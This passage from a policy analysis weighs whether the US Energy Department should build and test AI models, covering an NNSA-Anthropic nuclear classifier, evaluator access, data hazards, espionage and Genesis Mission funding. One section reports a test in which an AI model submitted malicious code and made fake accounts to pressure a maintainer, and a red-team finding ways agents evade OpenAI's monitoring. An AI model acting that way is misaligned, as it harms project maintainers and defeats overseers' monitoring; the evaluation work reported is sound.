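For that reason the company does not get its model's graded answers back. Instead, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that staff without security clearances could read, to help tell worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a second AI system that sorts conversations into those two groups. In August 2025 it reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests and was already running on some of Claude's traffic. The tests used synthetic conversations, so the figure may not hold for real users, very few of whom ask about nuclear weapons.

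The laboratories have worked on other risks too. In July 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of how much GPT-4o could help people with biology laboratory tasks. That November the Commerce Department set up a task force on testing models for national security risks, with members from DOE and ten of its laboratories. The nuclear work has produced the clearest result, a safeguard in use on a commercial product. That work combined NNSA's knowledge of weapons with Anthropic's knowledge of models, and NNSA staff did not need to have trained a frontier model to take part.

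### Must evaluators train frontier models?

Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the government needs its own models because cutting-edge AI safety research requires public employees and independent researchers to build and test frontier models. Lockwood replied that this would mean competing directly with the largest AI companies, which he called "not tractable, full stop."

At the 2023 Senate hearing, Stevens gave a different reason for a large program. Nextgov's *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach* quotes him as saying that more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China, far too many to assess by hand. He wanted to assess them with supercomputers and other AI systems. This is a good argument for giving evaluators computers and automated tools, but they can use both without training a frontier model.

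The record since then favors the view that evaluators do not need to build their own frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has never trained one. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, does not train frontier models either. Its *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors those runs for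 its most capable models.

Both organizations relied on access that the companies chose to give. The same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its models and found that examples left out of the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. Access is therefore the main weakness of outside evaluation. Training a DOE frontier model would teach the government a lot about how such models behave in general, but it would not let anyone inspect OpenAI's monitoring the way a law requiring access would.

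Evaluators learn something from training models, because they can change the data or the method and see what happens. They can do much of this on a small scale. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* notes that most published work on evaluation avoids the cost of creating an industry-scale model by using models others have trained. It estimates that computing for an evaluation program would cost millions of dollars a year, and suggests building smaller models from scratch for some experiments.

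### Is DOE neutral?

Stevens called DOE a "trusted neutral party" in 2024. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organizations to collaborate on the Genesis Mission. Nearly all are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. DOE now wants these companies' tools and computers for its most prominent program, so it would be awkward for the department to publicly criticize one of their models harshly. The agreements do not make its tests dishonest, and testing needs some cooperation anyway.

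Building a frontier model would worsen DOE's conflict of interest, because the department would be evaluating its competitors' models, and someone else would have to evaluate its own. Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of DOE, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress voted in 1974 to break it up and give the regulation to a separate body.

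Stevens may agree, since he thought DOE was "probably not the right organization" to lead on regulation and wanted it to advise whoever did. NNSA can advise on nuclear risks, where no other civilian agency has the knowledge. DOE has no comparable advantage in judging whether a model deceives its users or writes malicious code.

### Evaluation in the Commerce Department

Most of the alternatives would put evaluation in the Commerce Department, which already has a small testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding a National AI Laboratory. A contractor would run it, as contractors run most of DOE's laboratories, so that federal hiring rules would not apply. The federation says new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. A pilot with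 dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent centers of this kind took about 18 months to set up.

This plan also has a conflict of interest, because the same laboratory would look for dangers in American models and help promote them abroad. Export promotion is a central part of Commerce's job, so moving evaluation there would replace a department that uses the companies' products with one that helps sell them. The move would not protect evaluators from politics either, since Trump's order against Anthropic applied to every agency and a future order could too.

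Three 2026 proposals in Congress would create a regulator inside Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which comes closest to solving the access problem. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the weakest of the three on standards because it sets no binding federal requirements. None had become law by early December. Under any of these designs, the regulator would still need NNSA's cleared staff for nuclear questions, but it could use them without DOE becoming the lead agency.

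### Training data as a hazard

If DOE trained models on its most sensitive data, it could create the danger that evaluators look for. A commercial model's information about weapons comes mainly from public sources. A model trained on test results, or on what makes a pathogen spread, may store some of that information in its parameters, and a user may be able to extract it with the right prompt. Laboratories control secret documents individually and show each only to people who need it. A model trained on thousands of these documents combines their contents, and may produce answers that can't be found in any single one. If somebody steals the parameters, the laboratory cannot get them back.

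The danger does not depend on the model's size, so DOE's preference for specialist models does not remove it. In biology, specialist models may even be more dangerous, because a model trained directly on biological data might propose something new, whereas a language model might explain existing knowledge to people who lack it.

DOE asked for comments on FASST in September 2024, and Hanke and colleagues gave the most detailed answer on these risks. They want most biological data to stay open, but they would give only researchers who show a legitimate need access to a narrow class of data about pathogens that could start a pandemic or be modified to do so. They advise against using DOE's resources for models likely to create pandemic-level risks, unless a formal review finds that the benefits outweigh them. If DOE builds such a model, they say it should keep the parameters private and guard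 against theft, including by insiders. They also want DOE to decide before testing which results would count as too dangerous and how it would respond, from restricting access to stopping development.

They also warn that testing can itself produce dangerous information. A list of questions that reveal a model's hazardous abilities is useful to attackers, and even a one-line public summary might attract them. They want DOE to keep these details secret and to use harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms when a test requires laboratory work. The need for secrecy is a good reason to do some evaluation inside government, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the evaluators did their job.

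Other comments differed on how much to publish. Mozilla (2024) wanted FASST's models and data to be public by default, arguing that open source is safer because many people can look for flaws. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) proposed that DOE use safety tests to decide which parts of a model to release and how carefully to check who is using them. It also recommended that DOE work with METR and the Commerce Department's testers, and look for failures that involve no malicious user.

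Mozilla's default suits most of what DOE would build, such as models of batteries or the weather. But its security argument comes from ordinary software, where developers can fix a flaw once somebody finds it. If a model can provide dangerous information about pathogens, publishing a corrected version doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. The Johns Hopkins rules are better for the small group of models with this kind of flaw.

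### Espionage

Partnerships with companies add another risk. Jacob Wentz points out in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the weapons laboratories keep nuclear secrets on isolated networks but do much of their AI work on less restricted systems. A spy who broke into those systems to steal a company's model might also pick up information related to nuclear weapons. American officials might then mistake commercial theft for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal and respond far more forcefully. Fear of such a response might deter some spies, but Wentz expects attackers to turn from the laboratories to less secure partners that hold the same data.

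Wentz recommends that the government give organizations access to shared scientific data only after rigorous approval and identity checks, and keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. He also recommends that it share threat intelligence with AI companies, as it does with operators of critical infrastructure.

Building models in-house would leave fewer partners to attack but make the laboratories a more valuable target. Sitaraman and Pascal trust the government to protect such models because of its long experience with nuclear weapons and state secrets. Lockwood says frontier companies guard their training facilities at least as well as the government guards classified data centers, and asks for evidence that the government does better. Neither side offers a direct comparison. A frontier model trained on weapons data would need better protection than either a commercial model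 or a classified archive, because a thief could get the contents of both by copying one set of files.

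## Should the Energy Department lead, and at what cost to its other work?

Even if the government should build some AI models, DOE does not have to lead the work. Stevens claimed that no other agency was as well placed, and the evidence for that is mostly about scale. DOE carried out the $1.8 billion exascale project, and by November 2025 it ran the three fastest supercomputers in the world, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Its Office of Science, which pays for most of the civilian laboratories, also runs 28 of DOE's shared research facilities, such as X-ray light sources and particle accelerators. The weapons laboratories add classified computers and staff with security clearances, and no other civilian agency has all of these resources.

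### Support in the Senate

The Senate's energy committee took for granted that the department should lead when it titled its September 12, 2024, hearing *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*. The chairman, Joe Manchin, had introduced a bill with Lisa Murkowski to authorize FASST. The bill would have had the laboratories develop foundation models and check the safety of new language models. Manchin thought it "just common sense" to use laboratories that taxpayers had already paid for. He also submitted a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron, which make supercomputers or their parts and stood to sell the department more of them.

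Two of the three witnesses, Helena Fu of DOE and Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge, worked for the department or one of its laboratories. The hearing is good evidence of political support, but nobody there argued that a different agency should lead.

The sharpest criticism was about security. John Barrasso, the committee's senior Republican, praised DOE's computers but said the department and its laboratories had "failed to take the China threat seriously." He complained that DOE had received an unclassified outside study of the laboratories' counterintelligence work, classified it, and then refused to release it. The criticism is awkward for DOE because its case depends partly on its ability to keep secrets.

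### Overlap with the National Science Foundation

Manchin also asked whether Congress was paying the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at universities, to recreate what DOE already had. NSF was leading a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students shared access to computers. All three witnesses called the agencies' roles complementary. Fu said NSF trains people and gives grants across the country, while DOE takes on specific problems that need large teams. DOE had kept Summit, an older Oak Ridge supercomputer, running longer so that the pilot could use it.

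Genesis has made this division less clear. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that DOE had awarded four laboratories $40 million for an American Science Cloud, which will host AI models and scientific data for the wider research community. That is close to what NSF's resource does. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who runs Genesis, told a House hearing that other agencies had asked DOE to avoid duplication and let them build on its platform. One platform may well cost less than two, but if DOE's platform replaced NSF's, researchers whose work does not fit DOE's list of problems would lose out.

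The laboratories also rely heavily on NSF for new students and training, Gleason told the senators. The Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more* says the Trump administration has already fired nearly half of NSF's employees and tried to cut its budget by nearly half. Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden White House science official, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Genesis should be part of a larger federal research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work.

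### Three tests for mission creep

An agency with excellent equipment may still be the wrong one if the new work pulls it away from its purpose. The critics quoted here complain about Genesis's cost and breadth rather than mission creep as such, so the following tests are the author's own:

- Does the work fall within the mission Congress has given DOE?
- Does DOE already have the expertise?
- Would the work displace something that only DOE can do?

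Nuclear simulation meets all three criteria. NNSA is responsible for the weapons stockpile, and the laboratories have relied on simulation since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. No other agency can do this work. A model that speeds up the simulations would help NNSA do a job it already has.

General biomedical models do much worse. DOE supported the Human Genome Project and produces isotopes for medicine. But the House Science Committee describes the department's mission as meeting energy, environmental and nuclear challenges, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) knows far more about disease. NIH now has its own "Bio Genesis Mission", according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). DOE can reasonably lend it computers. If DOE led the work itself, it would have to hire medical experts, and the models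 would need the same machines that Stevens expected his own plan to fill completely. The department seems to recognize this, since the biology projects among its October 2026 awards deal with crops, microbes and enzymes, which are closer to its usual work.

Partnerships that help AI companies grow are the hardest case. They are probably within DOE's mission, because Congress paid for some of them. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025), from an advocacy site hostile to the administration, concedes that the 2025 budget law appropriated $150 million for AI partnerships between laboratories and companies. DOE has also long developed supercomputers with their manufacturers. But partnerships can take money from other research. Google promised Genesis $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits, which let scientists use its models and computers for free. When the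 credits run out, laboratories that have built their work around Google's products will have to pay for them out of research budgets. A partnership passes the third test if DOE would want the scientific result anyway and can afford to continue the work without the gift.

### Requests, laws and awards

People often quote sums for DOE's AI work without distinguishing between requests, authorizations, appropriations and awards. A request is what the president asks Congress for. An authorization permits a program and usually caps its funding, but provides no money. An appropriation provides the money, and an award commits it to a project. Zhang reported the 2025 sums below, and Wilkinson (2026) reported those for fiscal 2027 in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

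| Amount | Kind of figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| $2.4 billion a year for five years | Authorization in Manchin and Murkowski's bill, the DOE AI Act, 2024 | Never became law; lapsed in January 2025 |
| $455 million | President Biden's request for AI at DOE, fiscal 2025 | Congress held the Office of Science flat at $8.24 billion |
| $150 million, plus $115 million for NNSA | Appropriation in the July 2025 budget law | Paid for some of the first Genesis awards |
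| $320 million | Awards, December 2025 | Went largely to national laboratories |
| $1.2 billion | President Trump's request for a new AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | Both chambers rejected it |
| $467.8 million | Ceiling for Genesis work in a Senate draft, fiscal 2027 | Still under negotiation in late November 2026 |

Congress has never appropriated close to what laboratory staff proposed. Gil told Wilkinson that Genesis was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". When he spoke, a stopgap law due to expire on December 11 was funding DOE at 2026 levels.

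The more than $5 billion that the White House announced in July 2026 is the sum of what many agencies say they will spend. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and would cover research awards, data sets and facilities. The Defense Department said it was on track to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in a later year, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Congress had not yet appropriated money for any later year. DOE put over $250 million of its own budget into that summer's research awards, about 5% of the $5 billion. The companies' $2.5 billion is separate from the White House total.

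### Did Genesis take money from other research?

Democrats have objected that the administration was cutting the science that Genesis depends on. At the House hearing in December 2025, Representative Deborah Ross of North Carolina said she was enthusiastic about Genesis but pointed to billions of dollars in terminated grants, the firing of "world-class scientists", and a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science. The proposed cut was actually 14%, from $8.24 billion to $7.09 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*. Congress rejected it and gave the office slightly more than before.

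The freezes also affected other agencies. In July 2026, House members asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. He replied that he wasn't aware of the details, and said the same day that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

A more specific charge is that DOE diverted money from its existing science programs to Genesis. Physicists worried about this from the start. When DOE announced its AI and quantum office in November 2025, Cho, a reporter for *Science*, wrote that the department could form it by taking pieces from the Office of Science. By April 2026, two writers had published large figures on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software. Griffin (2026), in *DOE's AI Genesis Mission Shifts Funds From Traditional Grants*, wrote that DOE was reallocating nearly 10% of an $8.4 billion budget, and Almeida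 (2026) wrote that nuclear physicists would lose roughly a third of their program budgets.

In a November 2026 interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds.

The budget documents do not support the blog's numbers. Ten percent of $8.4 billion is $840 million, but the grant competition Griffin was describing offered $293 million, or 3.5% of the $8.4 billion. Congress raised the nuclear physics budget by 5% for 2026, to $866 million. *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP)* (Rameika, 2026), a set of DOE slides, shows that research gets only 23% of that budget, about $200 million, and that the rest goes to running and building facilities. DOE could therefore cut research grants deeply even as the program's total budget rose.

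Gil's denial is also hard to accept in full. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says most of the money for the first awards came from DOE's regular appropriations or the laboratories' own discretionary research funds. Zhang noted in 2025 that DOE had opened the competitions for some of the December awards in 2024, before Genesis existed. So part of Genesis is older AI work under a new name, which takes no money from other research, and part is probably funded with money that other research would have received. Some of that money has gone back to the same fields, since the awards include particle physics and accelerators. DOE could settle the argument by publishing how much of each program's 2026 research money went to Genesis.

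The administration's budget request for 2027 is much clearer evidence of a trade-off. It would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion while giving the AI and quantum office $1.2 billion, mainly to support three new AI supercomputers. Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the $1.2 billion would come from unspent funds for hydrogen projects, so nominally it was not taken from the science programs. The House Science Committee nevertheless described the money as reallocated from the Office of Science.

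The proposed cuts fail the displacement test. Biological and environmental research would have lost 54% of its funding, and DOE would have closed a facility that measures how clouds and particles in the air affect sunlight and heat. DOE bases much of its claim to be the right agency for scientific AI on unusual data like this, and computers cannot replace the measurements if no one takes them.

The House refused to trade DOE's other work for AI. Its bill would give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, and McKenzie reported that it includes $60 million for two of the new supercomputers, Equinox and Lux. The House committee also asked DOE for a briefing on how much future support Genesis will need.

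### The awards so far

The Department of Energy (DOE) says its 2026 competition offered Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported that DOE selected 278 projects in July from more than 5,000 applications, a success rate below 6%. In October DOE added six Phase I awards and 12 Phase II awards, and put the first year's total at 297. The 12 Phase II awards were worth $159 million combined, less than the cost of one frontier training run.

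The 12 projects in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) are again specialized. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a simulated copy of its fusion device. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and Lawrence Berkeley will lead work on software that runs and designs particle accelerators. Universities lead at least half of the projects. DOE provides money, computers and data, which is a good argument for DOE as a coordinator but a weaker one for its laboratories as the main builders.

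It is too early to judge the results. Gil said in October that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but he was referring to work they had done before the award. The Phase I projects from July will not finish until about April 2027.

Nine months is also short for research. A team that needs results by then to compete for a larger award has good reason to propose something it already knows will work. Kratsios has made a similar complaint about ordinary federal grants, which he thinks now attract fewer groundbreaking ideas, but a tighter deadline is a poor way to fix that. Gil's measures of success could add to the problem, because DOE could do well on most of them without discovering anything. He told the House hearing that he would look at computing capacity, the size and readiness of data sets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists use them.

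Dan Turner-Evans, who wrote the Institute for Progress's advice, argues that DOE's 26 official challenges are too many for a real moonshot. He thinks it should choose fewer, with clearly defined goals, in areas where the federal government adds something unique: basic science, classified research and national coordination. This would rule out most mission creep. But clear goals suit engineering better than basic science. A fusion company can say in advance how closely its simulation should match the real device, while physicists studying quarks often can't predict what they will find. DOE could set firm targets for shared data and software and leave open-ended questions to ordinary grants, as long as it doesn't pay for the targets by cutting those grants.
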